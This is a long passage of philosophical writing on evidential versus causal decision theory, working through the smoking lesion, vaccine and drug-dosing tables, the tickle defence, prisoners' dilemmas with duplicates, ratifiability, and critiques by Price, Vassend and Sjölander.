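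Another critic on the forum objected that the argument proves too much. If everyone who has ever fallen off a cliff was drunk and not following EDT, a sober follower of EDT could dismiss their deaths as irrelevant to her, just as she dismisses the smokers' cancers. The obvious answer is that she knows how falling kills people, and that it doesn't matter how they came to fall. She has no such reason to think that the lesion is as common among people who smoke after careful deliberation as among other smokers. This answer relies on knowledge of how falls and lesions work, and leaves open whether EDT needs such causal premises.

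A comment under the 2013 post quotes remarks made under an older post, *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, by a user called AlexMennen. AlexMennen had withdrawn a claim that EDT, properly understood, is equivalent to another decision theory, and later stopped endorsing EDT because of a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The comment is therefore not evidence that the 2013 post's argument was later retracted, although it gives that impression.

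### A wet lawn and a vaccine

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* illustrates the reply with a farmer who wants rain for his crops. Rain is more likely given that his lawn is wet, and his lawn will certainly be wet if he turns on the sprinklers. On the critics' reading of EDT, he should turn them on to get good news about the rain.

The inference is invalid even as probability theory. The chance that a fair die lands on 4 is 1/6, or 1/3 given that it lands on an even number. But given that it lands on 2, which is also even, the chance of a 4 is zero. Similarly, a wet lawn can be evidence of rain even if a lawn that the farmer has just watered is not. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, that rain always wets the lawn, and that dew wets it on another 10% of days. A farmer who finds the lawn wet should be 75% confident that it has rained. If he supposes instead that he turns on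 the sprinklers, he should still be only 30% confident of rain, because he knows from experience that the sprinklers wet the lawn in any weather. His conditional credences therefore give him no reason to water the lawn.

A reader of the post responded with a vaccine example, and another reader supplied figures that were consistent with each other. In a population of 20,000 they come out like this:

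| | Low-risk | High-risk | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Of these, infected | 27 (9%) | 510 (30%) | 537 (26.85%) |
| Not vaccinated | 15,700 | 2,300 | 18,000 |
| Of these, infected | 1,727 (11%) | 920 (40%) | 2,647 (14.7%) |

The vaccine helps both high-risk and low-risk people. But infection is almost twice as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, because high-risk people know they are at risk and seek out the vaccine. The objection is that under EDT a parent should vaccinate a child if she knows the child is low-risk or knows the child is high-risk, but not if she doesn't know the child's risk.

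That would follow if she used 26.85% and 14.7% as her credences. However, a parent who has seen the whole table can do better. Since 80% of the population is low-risk, and she knows nothing else about her child's risk, she is 80% confident that the child is low-risk. Then

P(infection | I vaccinate) = 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.132

P(infection | I do not vaccinate) = 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.168

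So EDT favours the vaccine however confident she is that the child is low-risk. If that confidence is q, the vaccine lowers her credence in infection by 0.02q + 0.10(1 − q), which is always between 2 and 10 percentage points. At q = 0.1, for instance, her credence in infection is 27.9% with the vaccine and 37.1% without it.

Both calculations use the same infection rates for the two groups, and differ only in how they weight them. To arrive at 26.85%, the parent would have to become 85% confident that her child is high-risk merely on the supposition that she vaccinates, having started at 20%. Among the people in the table, getting the vaccine was evidence of high risk because they were responding to what they knew about themselves. She doesn't know her child's risk, so she can't be responding to it. As one commenter observed, if people choose according to their known risk, a choice made in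 ignorance never occurs in the data. The parent is like the visitor to the two towns whose host tossed a coin. (If she leans towards the vaccine because the child is always ill, that is another matter, but then she should count the illnesses as evidence directly. Whether doing so removes all the evidence in her choice is the question behind the tickle defence.)

Shpitser's example can be treated in much the same way. Consider a doctor who is deciding in advance whether to give a new patient the drug at both opportunities or at neither. In the records, 360 of the 420 patients who had the drug twice had poor vital signs, because poor signs were what prompted the second dose. Her own plan doesn't depend on the signs. If she gives the first dose, she should therefore expect poor signs with a probability of 40%, as among all the patients who got the drug the first time, and if she withholds it,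 60%. Her credences are

P(death | drug both times) = 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.19

P(death | drug neither time) = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48

Under EDT she should give the drug. This agrees with the g-formula, the method Shpitser recommends. He pointed out that a more familiar correction gives the wrong result here. It gives the vital signs the same weights whether or not the patient has had the first dose, so it leaves out the drug's effect on those signs. With the invented figures, it yields 22.5% and 42.5%, which understates the drug's benefit.

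Shpitser would object that the doctor has borrowed her answer from causal theory, because she relied on knowing that past doctors chose by the vital signs alone. He argues that two causal structures can produce identical records yet call for different treatments. This objection concerns where her credences come from. The original charge was that someone following EDT must compare 35% with 23%, and the defenders are right to reject it.

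The reply does not remove every correlation between a chooser and other people. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* stresses that the reply gives no excuse for defecting against a copy of oneself. A player's copy shares whatever peculiar reasons she has for her choice, so even if she knows she is unlike the players in the record, she is still like her copy.

### A parent with only the raw table

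The vaccine calculation worked because the parent knew the infection rates in each group. Suppose instead that she has never heard of risk groups and has only the last column of the table, which puts infection at 26.85% among vaccinated people and 14.7% among everyone else. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* accepts that a parent who knew nothing more should refuse the vaccine. It also accepts that a farmer who knew only that wet ground goes with rain, and that sprinklers wet the ground, would be right to turn the sprinklers on. The reader who worked out the vaccine figures agrees that the raw percentages are the right credences for someone in the parent's position, unless the parent notices that the vaccine wasn't assigned at random.

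In this restricted case, some of EDT's own defenders concede that its advice follows the past correlation. The advice is unfortunate, since the vaccine would protect the child. But a causal theorist who had only the same two percentages could not tell that either. The percentages could be the same whether the vaccine was harmful or it was helpful and mostly vulnerable people took it. To apply CDT, the theorist would need a view about which of these is true, and could not get it from the percentages alone.

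Few real parents know so little. Anyone who understands the word "vaccine" will suspect that people who get vaccinated differ from those who don't, and under EDT that suspicion should affect a parent's credences. Suppose she considers two hypotheses. On the first, her child is a typical case, so the raw percentages apply. On the second, the difference in the table is due to selection, and the vaccine would lower the child's risk from 16.8% to 13.2%. Let h be her credence in the first hypothesis, and assume it is the same whichever option she considers. Vaccinating then changes her credence in infection by about 12.1h − 3.6(1 − h) percentage points, which is negative only if h is below about 23%. A vague worry about selection is therefore not enough to justify vaccinating, because she has to be at least about 77% confident that selection explains the figures.

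## Whether knowing one's own reasons removes the evidence

Once the amnesiac learned the name of her town, her choice stopped being evidence about her partner. Many defenders of EDT think that knowing one's own mind has much the same effect. If a lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, someone who already feels that desire has evidence of the lesion before she decides, and smoking gives her no further evidence. This argument is called the tickle defence, after an imaginary version of Newcomb's problem in which the player feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box.

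### Noticing a craving

Suppose a gene causes cancer and makes people crave cigarettes, and the craving is the only way it affects whether they smoke. In an invented population of 2,000, half have the craving. Of those with the craving, 80% carry the gene, compared with 10% of those without it.

| | Craving | No craving | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Of these, carry the gene | 720 (80%) | 10 (10%) | 730 (73%) |
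| Non-smokers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Of these, carry the gene | 80 (80%) | 90 (10%) | 170 (17%) |

In the last column, smoking is strong evidence of the gene. But among people with the craving, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to carry it, so the craving screens off the act from the gene:

P(gene | I smoke, craving) = P(gene | craving) = 0.8

In the earlier version, smoking was worth 5, cancer was worth −100, and the gene raised the risk of cancer from 20% to 80%. With these payoffs, smoking has an expected utility 28.6 lower than abstaining for a typical member of this population who knows nothing about her cravings. For someone who has noticed her craving, it is 5 higher. Noticing the craving is unwelcome because it raises her credence that she has the gene from 45% to 80%, but abstaining would not lower that credence again.

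Most causes don't produce such a convenient sensation. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational person can do without one, because a hidden cause can lead her to act only by affecting what she believes and wants. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in a few lines. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. If the gene works only through T, then given T it makes no difference to how likely she is to smoke:

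P(I smoke | T, gene) = P(I smoke | T, no gene)

The table has this property, with the craving as T. Among people with the craving, 90% smoke whether or not they have the gene (720 of the 800 with it and 180 of the 200 without it). Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so given T, her smoking also makes no difference to how likely she is to have the gene. Since she knows T, her credences already take it into account, and under EDT she should smoke.

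The argument would fail if the gene affected how she gets from her desires to a decision, for instance by turning people into causal theorists. Eells thought a rational agent would dismiss this possibility, because she would expect her training and other sources of her rationality to overwhelm any such influence. That is reasonable for most lesions, but probability theory doesn't guarantee it.

In the fourth chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed uses a version of this defence with two premises. The first is that the undesirable condition produces the act only through the agent's present beliefs and desires. The second is that she knows enough about these that her act gives her no further evidence about them. Ahmed uses the defence to argue that the medical cases are not counterexamples to EDT. He doesn't use it to make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and he still recommends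 taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he objected that a decision theory should also apply to people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. The table shows how much self-knowledge the defence can require. Suppose a woman is 95% confident that she has the craving, and thinks it would affect her choice as much as it affects other people's. Smoking would make her more confident that she has the craving, and abstaining would make her less confident, so her credence that she has the gene would be about 22 percentage points higher if she smoked than if she abstained. With these payoffs, EDT favours smoking only if that gap is below about 8 points, so according to EDT she should abstain. She would have to be about 98.5% confident that she has the craving before EDT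 favoured smoking.

She may have good reason to think her choice will reveal less than that. Other people smoke because they crave a cigarette, while she is working through a decision problem. If she thinks someone deliberating as she is would smoke 60% of the time with the craving and 40% without it, the gap at 95% confidence is under 3 points, and she should smoke. So the defence requires less self-knowledge from people whose choices depend less on the inclination.

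In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) answers Lewis by arguing that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, whether or not anyone can always follow them. This is a fair way to compare theories, but it doesn't help the woman who is 95% sure, who still has to decide whether to smoke.

### A partner in place of the gene

The defence works equally well against some correlations between players. Suppose that two siblings share a temperament, either warm or wary, that warm people cooperate 90% of the time and wary people 10%, and that each sibling decides separately. The numbers are the same as in the example of the two towns, so a sibling who thinks the two temperaments equally likely has a Δ of 0.64, while one who knows her temperament has a Δ of 0 and should defect.

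A duplicate is different. Suppose the volunteer from the duplicating machine lists everything she can discover about her own mind. She is mildly inclined to be generous, she dislikes being exploited, and she finds EDT persuasive. Her duplicate could write the same list. But she hasn't yet worked out what these considerations add up to, and whatever she concludes, her duplicate will probably conclude too.

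By analogy, someone might know that two identical calculators are both multiplying 4,871 by 369 without having done the multiplication herself. She can still find out what the second will display by looking at the first, even though she knows the inputs.

In terms of Eells's argument, the step that fails is the one that made the gene irrelevant given T. With the duplicate's choice in place of the gene, it would require that

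P(I cooperate | T, duplicate cooperates) = P(I cooperate | T, duplicate defects)

If the volunteer is undecided and keeps her earlier estimate of a 90% chance of shared reasoning, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 0.05. Her beliefs and desires leave open how she will resolve them, and the duplicate's choice is evidence about that.

Ahmed also treats prisoners' dilemmas differently from the medical cases. A prisoner can realistically think that her partner resembles her in ways that bear on the choice, and at Lewis's stakes even a slight resemblance is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) similarly distinguishes genes from predictors. It argues that a gene that influences a choice is equivalent to a predictor who makes the predictions come true by interfering with the choice, and that EDT and CDT diverge only when the predictor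 really predicts. A duplicate doesn't interfere with the agent's choice, and its reasoning is an excellent basis for predicting that choice.

### Whether deliberation removes the rest

Jeffrey thought that self-knowledge could remove the evidence even between prisoners who think alike. In his view, a person acts on the credences she has when she finishes deliberating, and by then she knows what she has decided. He remarked that a prisoner who knows her decision already knows nearly as much about the other's choice as she will once she has acted.

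The remark is true, but it does not show that Δ is zero. Suppose the volunteer is 99% sure that she will defect. She is then 94.1% confident that her duplicate will defect too, and actually defecting would raise this only to 95%, so it would give her little new evidence. Cooperating would give her much more, because it would make her 95% confident that her duplicate cooperates as well. Her Δ is still 0.9, and if she follows EDT, she has strong reason to change her mind.

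So deliberation would have to alter the conditional credences themselves, and Huttegger offers a model in which it does. At each moment the agent has a credence p that she will defect, which rises while defection has the higher expected utility and falls while cooperation does. Huttegger applies the model to Newcomb's problem, but it fits the giving game just as well. With c = 1 and b = 3, p falls when Δ is above 1/3 and rises when Δ is below 1/3. If deliberation left Δ at 0.9, the agent would become certain of cooperating.

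Eells and Jeffrey expected the dependence to disappear as she became sure what she would do. Skyrms showed that this assumption doesn't reliably lead to the causal theorist's choice. As an invented example, suppose Δ = 3.6p(1 − p), where p is her probability of defecting. Then Δ is 0.9 when she is undecided and shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty either way. Starting undecided, she leans towards cooperating until p is about 0.10, where Δ has dropped to 1/3 and the two acts are equally good. If p fell any further, defection would look better and p would rise again, so she settles at about 90% confidence that she will cooperate. She ends up certain of defecting only if p was above about 0.90 to begin with.

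Huttegger instead lets Δ shrink as deliberation goes on, however sure the agent is of her choice. She keeps examining her attitudes even when the two acts look equally good. She may lean towards cooperation for a while, but eventually Δ falls below 1/3, and she then moves towards defection until she is certain of it. In Newcomb's problem, the same process ends with her taking both boxes. Δ doesn't have to reach zero, only to fall below the threshold, which is 0.001 with the standard sums.

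Even complete independence would not make EDT and CDT agree about every problem. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a man in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message whenever there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the message has influenced him. Going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn. As he deliberates, he becomes surer that he will go, and so surer that there is popcorn. By the time his act adds no evidence, he is nearly certain that there is popcorn whether or not he goes, and EDT recommends going. Sobel thinks the man should obviously stay in his seat, since he began nearly sure that the popcorn was gone.

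Khan finds another disagreement in a story in which Death has predicted where a woman called Tereza will be tomorrow and will go there to kill her. She values survival at 10 and loses 1 if she flees from Damascus to Aleppo. If she thinks the prediction is 99% reliable and her two conditional credences move towards each other at equal rates, Huttegger's process leads her to stay for certain. On a well-known causal treatment, she instead flees with probability 0.474. Neither example affects the giving game, where defecting is better by c whatever the partner does, so a low enough Δ always makes defecting the better choice.

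### What the chooser supposes

The result then depends on whether Δ would shrink in this way. Huttegger assumes that it would, as part of Eells's idea that deliberators learn about their own inclinations, but acknowledges that this assumption can fail. It fails if the agent believes that a predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by thinking. But Huttegger argues that such an agent is in a peculiar position, because she thinks that something other than her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts influences what she does. She therefore doesn't expect to act with integrity, which for Huttegger means acting purely on those three things.

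This diagnosis doesn't seem to fit the volunteer. Even if she acts with complete integrity and nothing hidden influences her choice, her duplicate will probably still match her, because it applies the same rule to the same reasons. If anything, integrity makes the match more reliable, since the two are less likely to diverge by accident.

Huttegger could reply that once the volunteer knows her final credences, her utilities and her decision rule, she can deduce what both she and her duplicate will do, so her act provides no further evidence. But if T entails that she defects, her credence in cooperating given T is zero, and the usual ratio formula does not define her credence about what her duplicate does if she cooperates. Huttegger defines such credences by continuity with nearby states in which the act has a small probability. For the volunteer, the conditional credences in those states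 are 0.95 and 0.05, so continuity alone gives a Δ of 0.9. It gives zero only if something else has already removed the dependence between her act and her duplicate's.

The disagreement depends on what she supposes when she imagines performing the act she is not going to perform. She might suppose that her reasoning goes as expected but she then fails to carry out her decision. That accident would give her no evidence about the duplicate. Or she might suppose that her reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion, in which case the duplicate's probably does too.

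Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability is built on the first kind of supposition. Skyrms (1990) writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey introduced it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* as an equilibrium concept for individual choice. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives when the agent supposes that she has finally decided on it. Sobel applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which both prisoners get four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Only confessing is ratifiable here. If a prisoner has decided to confess, her partner has almost certainly decided the same, so confessing means about four years and a last-minute failure to confess means about ten. If she has decided to stay silent, her partner is almost certainly silent too,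 so she would do better to confess and go free.

But deliberation is about which decision to reach, and there the second supposition seems the right one. A decision to stay silent brings about one year and a decision to confess about four. (Sobel rightly calls ratifiability a revision of Jeffrey's theory, since it replaces the rule of choosing the best news.)

The first supposition does not always remove the dependence either. Bas van Fraassen suggested to Jeffrey that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision could well stop the other in the same way. Then even a slip is evidence about the partner, so silence is ratifiable and confessing is not. Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as a general rule because of this example. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that no amount of self-knowledge helps here, because the slips don't depend on the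 prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation. Armendt, a causal theorist, counts it against EDT that it would still recommend silence.

Eells and Elliott Sober replied that a person should regard the direction of any slip as random, and that if she expects outside forces to make her act fit the correlation, standards of rational choice hardly apply to her. Armendt answers that a tendency to slip one way can fall far short of making an act inevitable, and that advice is still useful in such cases. Armendt seems right, though Sobel doubts that the case is realistic. The obvious causes of failing to carry out a decision are events like a stroke, and it would be strange to expect two prisoners to have strokes at the same time.

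Shared slips are therefore a minor reason for Δ to remain positive once the chooser knows her own reasons. Much more often, Δ would remain positive because her partner's choice varies with how she weighs her reasons, and not just with the reasons she can list beforehand. It would also remain positive if her partner understood her better than she understands herself. In either case, the remaining Δ has to exceed c/b to justify cooperating. If her partner merely shares her background or temperament, Δ may fall to zero once she knows her own reasons.

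### Trust, poker and job interviews

Nate Soares argues that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere, because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions and others act on it. For example, a fleeting expression may reveal that someone is untrustworthy, and she may lose the other party's cooperation before she has done anything. DiGiovanni (2023) replies with the tickle defence in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*.

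In the giving game, a player's partner might watch her face before choosing. Trustworthy people have open faces and tend to cooperate, so cooperating looks like evidence that her partner saw an open face. But she already knows a good deal about how trustworthy she is and what she has just been thinking. DiGiovanni suggests that the telltale expression comes from seriously considering the antisocial act. If so, a player who has spent the last minute planning to keep the money should already expect that her face has shown it. If she then decided to pay after all, her decision would be little evidence that she had looked honest throughout.

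Soares also gives the example of a job candidate, who he says should resolve to be bold because people who know they are going to be bold have a confident manner. DiGiovanni agrees with the advice but thinks a causal theorist would accept it too, since the resolution causes the confident manner, which impresses the interviewer. To distinguish the theories, we would need a candidate who has already been shy for half the interview and considers acting boldly because it would be evidence that she made a good first impression. If she knows that this is her reason, she should not expect her boldness to be evidence of a good first impression.

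DiGiovanni likewise treats poker as a matter of controlling one's face to send profitable signals. A commenter objected that trying to look like someone who won't fold is different from being one. DiGiovanni answered that people become that kind of person by cultivating a habit, which then causally affects how others respond. This answer covers a player choosing which habits to acquire. It is less helpful to a player already at the table, who has to decide whether her opponent has seen something in her face that she doesn't know about.

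DiGiovanni claims only that introspection is plausibly good enough to leave too little dependence to affect the choice, not that it is perfect. Whether this is true depends on how well people introspect and on the stakes. If an observant partner leaves the player with a Δ of 0.05, she should defect when c = 1 and b = 3. In Lewis's version, where the threshold is 0.001, she should still decline the thousand. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, a talk abstract, also argues that cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare.

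Voting is a harder example because the evidence doesn't depend on reading anyone's face. A citizen who votes has evidence that people like her are voting too, although her own vote will almost certainly not change the result. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, reports that José Luis Bermúdez denies that such cases divide evidential and causal decision theory, since a realistic agent can gather the available information before she acts and will then learn nothing from acting. That is convincing for a voter who has turned out at every election and knew weeks ago that she would do so again. It is less convincing for someone who is still undecided on the morning of the vote and thinks that thousands of supporters of the same candidate are also weighing the rain against their sense of duty. She can't look up what she or they will decide, so her own decision gives her some evidence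 of theirs.

How much evidence her choice gives about the others' choices depends on how closely their thinking follows hers. As DiGiovanni notes, two people can use the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently, attend to different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in applying the theory. Suppose a follower of EDT meets another, who is a stranger to her. She thinks there is a 20% chance that his deliberation will parallel hers, and that otherwise his choice is independent of hers. Her Δ is then 0.2, and at the usual stakes both will defect if he sees the situation the same way.

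## Whether the credences depend on causal knowledge

A chooser usually needs to know something about how the world works to estimate Δ. The doctor deciding about the HIV drug relied on knowing why earlier doctors had given it, and the farmer relied on knowing what sprinklers do. Critics of EDT see a dilemma. If a chooser may have any conditional credences, EDT gives no definite recommendation. If only well-founded credences count, then perhaps her causal knowledge settles the choice and she is in effect following CDT.

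### One record, two causal structures

Shpitser had objected that different causal structures can produce identical records. For example, the structure a → b → c, in which a affects b and b affects c, can have the same joint distribution as a ← b ← c, in which c affects b and b affects a. This means that each combination of values has the same probability under both structures.

Suppose a record of 1,000 plays of the giving game shows whether the player cooperated (a), whether a lamp was on (b) and whether the partner cooperated (c), but not the order of these events.

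| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 405 | 5 |
| Only the player cooperated | 45 | 45 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 45 | 45 |
| Both defected | 5 | 405 |

Partners cooperated with 82% of cooperators and 18% of defectors, so R is 0.64. Two causal structures could explain this. In one, the player chooses first, cooperating usually switches on a lamp in the partner's room, and partners tend to cooperate when they see it. In the other, the roles are reversed: the partner chooses first and the lamp is in the player's room. If whoever chooses first cooperates half the time and each step works 90% of the time, the probability that both cooperate with the lamp on is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 in either case. Every other combination of choices and lamp state also has the same probability in both cases.

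Now a new player has to choose without seeing a lamp. With the usual stakes, she should pay if players influence partners, because paying is better by 0.92. If partners influence players, she should keep her money. Her payment can't cause her partner's cooperation, because he has already chosen, and it isn't evidence of his cooperation, because she can't be responding to a lamp she can't see. EDT and CDT agree in both cases, but she could never learn which case she is in from more data of the same kind.

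If her credence that the influence runs from players to partners is h, her Δ is 0.64h, and under EDT she should cooperate if h is above about 52%. She has to base h on something outside the record, such as the wiring of the lamp. She can do this and still follow EDT, though a critic will disagree, because facts about wiring are part of her total evidence and nothing in Jeffrey's formula prevents her from using them. A causal theorist would need the same information and would have the same threshold for h.

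### Copying the causal theorist's answer

Olav Benjamin Vassend raises the dilemma in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022). In his medical version of the smoking lesion, a study of 1,000 people finds more cancer among smokers, but genetic research suggests that a gene explains the correlation. A naive follower of EDT abstains, while a more sophisticated one holds the gene fixed, finds that smoking then makes no difference to cancer, and smokes. The gene is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the act and the outcome. Vassend argues that defenders of EDT imitate causal reasoning by conditioning on confounders, and he counts the tickle defence as an example.

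This description leaves out a step. Someone who doesn't know whether she has the gene has to average over the two possibilities, and the theories use different weights:

EDT: P(cancer | I smoke) = Σ P(cancer | I smoke, g) · P(g | I smoke)

CDT: Σ P(cancer | I smoke, g) · P(g)

Here g stands for having the gene or lacking it. The results are certain to agree only if the chooser thinks that smoking would tell her nothing about her genes. A defender of EDT has to argue for this from what the chooser knows about herself, and the argument can fail, as it did for the woman who was only 95% sure of her craving.

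Vassend also argues that if there are no limits on how people may justify their conditional credences, the difference between the theories disappears. Causal modellers write P(cancer | do(smoke)) for the probability of cancer if an intervention made the person smoke, cutting the link between her smoking and its usual causes. A follower of EDT could stipulate that her credence in cancer given smoking equals this probability, and do the same for every other choice, so that she would always agree with the causal theorist.

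But people can't stipulate their credences. The volunteer from the duplicating machine thinks there is a 90% chance that her duplicate will reason as she does. If she wrote down a Δ of zero because neither player influences the other, that number would not reflect her credences. EDT can therefore differ from CDT without restricting where credences come from. EDT doesn't specify which credences are reasonable, but CDT doesn't specify which causal beliefs are reasonable either.

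*Egan and Agents* proposes a revision of EDT that does use stipulated numbers. In one of its examples, from the philosopher Huw Price, Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A pre-migrainous state causes him both to eat chocolate and to get migraines, but eating chocolate doesn't cause migraines. The paper recommends that Coco use "fictive" conditional credences, which make the pre-migrainous state equally likely whether or not he eats chocolate, because he knows that eating it has no effect on that state. In the giving game, the same rule would set the volunteer's Δ to zero, so the revised theory would recommend defecting against her duplicate. The rule makes causal independence override her actual conditional credences, which ordinary EDT never does.

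### A computer best left alone

Vassend's main example has no confounder to hold fixed. A computer usually works well but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and its owner knows nothing about computers, so she should leave it alone. Vassend thinks the owner can reach this conclusion without precise probabilities, because leaving the computer alone does not change her credence that it will work, while tampering lowers that credence.

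Vassend argues that under EDT these claims can't both be true. Suppose that the computer has frozen in one week out of three, so that the owner is 2/3 confident that it will work next week. Suppose also that she would be only 1/3 confident if she tampered with it, and that she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will. If her credence given that she leaves it alone is also 2/3, her overall credence has to be

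0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63

which contradicts the 2/3 she started with. The same conflict arises with other figures, because her overall credence is an average of her credences given each act. (The proof overlooks one exception. If she is certain that she will leave the computer alone, both claims can hold.)

Causal theorists avoid the conflict by using two sets of probabilities. One describes the computer apart from its owner's choices, and the other describes what would happen if she performed each act. Vassend sees no reason for a follower of EDT to keep two sets, since the difference between them is causal.

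A follower of EDT can instead reject the claim that leaving the computer alone makes no difference to her credence. Supposing that she leaves it alone raises her credence that it will work from 0.63 to 0.67, because it rules out her breaking it. Vassend objects that her overall credence would no longer match the computer's past performance and would depend on her credences about her own acts. Neither consequence seems objectionable. The computer's past performance shows how it behaves when nobody tampers with it, so that record is a guide to her credence given that she leaves it alone. If she might tamper with it next week, her overall credence ought to be lower.

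The owner doesn't need exact figures for this either. She only needs to think that the computer will carry on as before if she leaves it alone and will probably get worse if she doesn't. Vassend would point out that these are causal beliefs. The example shows how naturally people rely on causal beliefs when forming conditional credences, but it doesn't show that EDT gives the owner bad advice or forces her into inconsistency.

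### Price's view of causal beliefs

Price accepts that causal beliefs guide conditional credences, and argues that this is their purpose. He defended EDT in *Against causal decision theory* (1986), which he later listed among the versions of the tickle defence. In *Agency and probabilistic causality*, where Coco first appeared, he applied his defence of EDT to theories of causation. He argued that a theory that defines causes by probabilities can exclude spurious causes by appealing to agency and effective strategies.

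Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, develops the idea by comparing causation with chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should normally be 50% confident that it will. Lewis called this link between chance and credence the Principal Principle, and thought that nobody could understand chance without it. Price proposes a similar link for causation. Roughly, B depends causally on A if an expert who was deciding whether to bring about A would treat A as evidence about B. He summarises the relation between the two decision theories as

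CDT = EDT + CP

where CP is the principle that causal beliefs should guide a person's credences about outcomes given her acts. On this view, someone who learns that a gene causes both smoking and cancer has learned that her own smoking would not be evidence of cancer. She hasn't borrowed anything from a rival theory, because her causal belief was already a belief about evidence, in a convenient form. Price compares it to being told that the thing in the bushes is dangerous, instead of having to work this out from its size, hunger and sharp claws.

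Price also uses the comparison against Lewis. Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin, where a bet on heads can win $100 and a bet on tails can win $50. A trustworthy source with a crystal ball reveals that when this person bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. With those credences, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis allowed that such information should override the known chances in forming credences. Price argues that evidence should override causation in the same way in Newcomb's problem. We can then either say that the choice affects the contents of the box, in an unusual sense, or keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" and admit that causation is not always a guide to rational choice. Price recommends taking one box either way. Gallow replies in *Decision and foreknowledge* that foreknowledge of this kind raises no new problems for CDT.

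Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn the dilemma back on causal theorists, using an example of Michael Dummett's. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. After months, he can find no ordinary explanation. Suppose that saying the word costs him tuppence. If causal theorists tell him to save his money because causes can't come after their effects, they need to explain why rational choice should respect that rule even here. If they instead define causes as whatever it is rational to use as a means, they can't settle whether he should say "Click!" by asking what saying it causes. The challenge is fair and shows that CDT also depends on judgments it doesn't supply.

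Price's answer works well for the smoking gene but less well for the duplicate. To decide which correlations a deliberating agent may ignore, he considers what would happen if a random device assigned people their acts. Nobody expects people assigned to smoke by a lottery to have the gene more often, so a smoker may ignore the correlation. A supernatural predictor might foresee even random choices, and then people assigned to take one box would be richer. Price accepts that more realistic predictors would fail this test.

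The duplicate would also fail Price's test. If a lottery made the volunteer's choice, her duplicate would be no more likely to match her than a stranger would. Under Price's test, her Δ would therefore be zero and she should defect. But she is making the choice by reasoning, and she believes that her duplicate's reasoning will probably reach the same conclusion.

Price argues that a correlation that survives deliberation must also survive a random choice, since leaving a decision to a random device is one way of deciding. The duplicate is a counterexample, because she and the volunteer will probably choose alike if the volunteer decides by reasoning, but not if the volunteer decides by tossing a coin. The duplicate will probably toss one too, but the two coins will land independently.

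He also argues that an agent can't regard her choice as correlated with a fact she could know beforehand, because she could then choose in a way that breaks the correlation. This argument doesn't apply to the volunteer either, because she doesn't know what her duplicate will do. She can accept that causal beliefs constrain her credences without treating her choice as random.

### Models of a population

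Sjölander's paper of June 2026 distinguishes objective averages from an agent's beliefs about them. E(U | A = a) is the average utility of the people in a population who perform act a, and E(U | A = a; M) is that average according to an agent's model M, which may be wrong. An EDT agent chooses the act with the highest estimate of this average. A CDT agent instead estimates E(U(a)), the average utility if an intervention made everyone perform a.

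Sjölander separates the estimates from the facts, and can then ask which theory works better when the estimates are correct. Sjölander imagines a policymaker who could make everyone adopt the same theory, perhaps through education. If the relevant estimates are correct, and a theory affects people's utility only through their acts, then a population following CDT does at least as well as one following EDT. In the smoking lesion, followers of EDT all abstain because they correctly estimate that smokers fare worse on average, while followers of CDT all smoke because they correctly estimate that smoking is harmless. With the payoffs used earlier, each follower of CDT is better off by 5.

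In Sjölander's diagram of the problem, however, the lesion affects neither which theory a person follows nor what her model contains. Together, these completely determine what a follower of EDT does. Sjölander notes that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, the lesion would have no effect on smoking. By the same reasoning, any followers of EDT who smoke because their models differ would have the lesion no more often than those who abstain.

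A woman who knows that she follows EDT and accepts the diagram should therefore think the lesion equally likely whether she smokes or abstains. If she uses these credences in Jeffrey's formula, she should smoke. She can agree with Sjölander about every average in the population and still reject the estimate for smokers as a guide to her own case. But she needs causal knowledge to arrive at these credences. If the lesion affected her model, for instance by making smoking seem safer, her choice could be evidence of the lesion, unless she already knew enough about her model.

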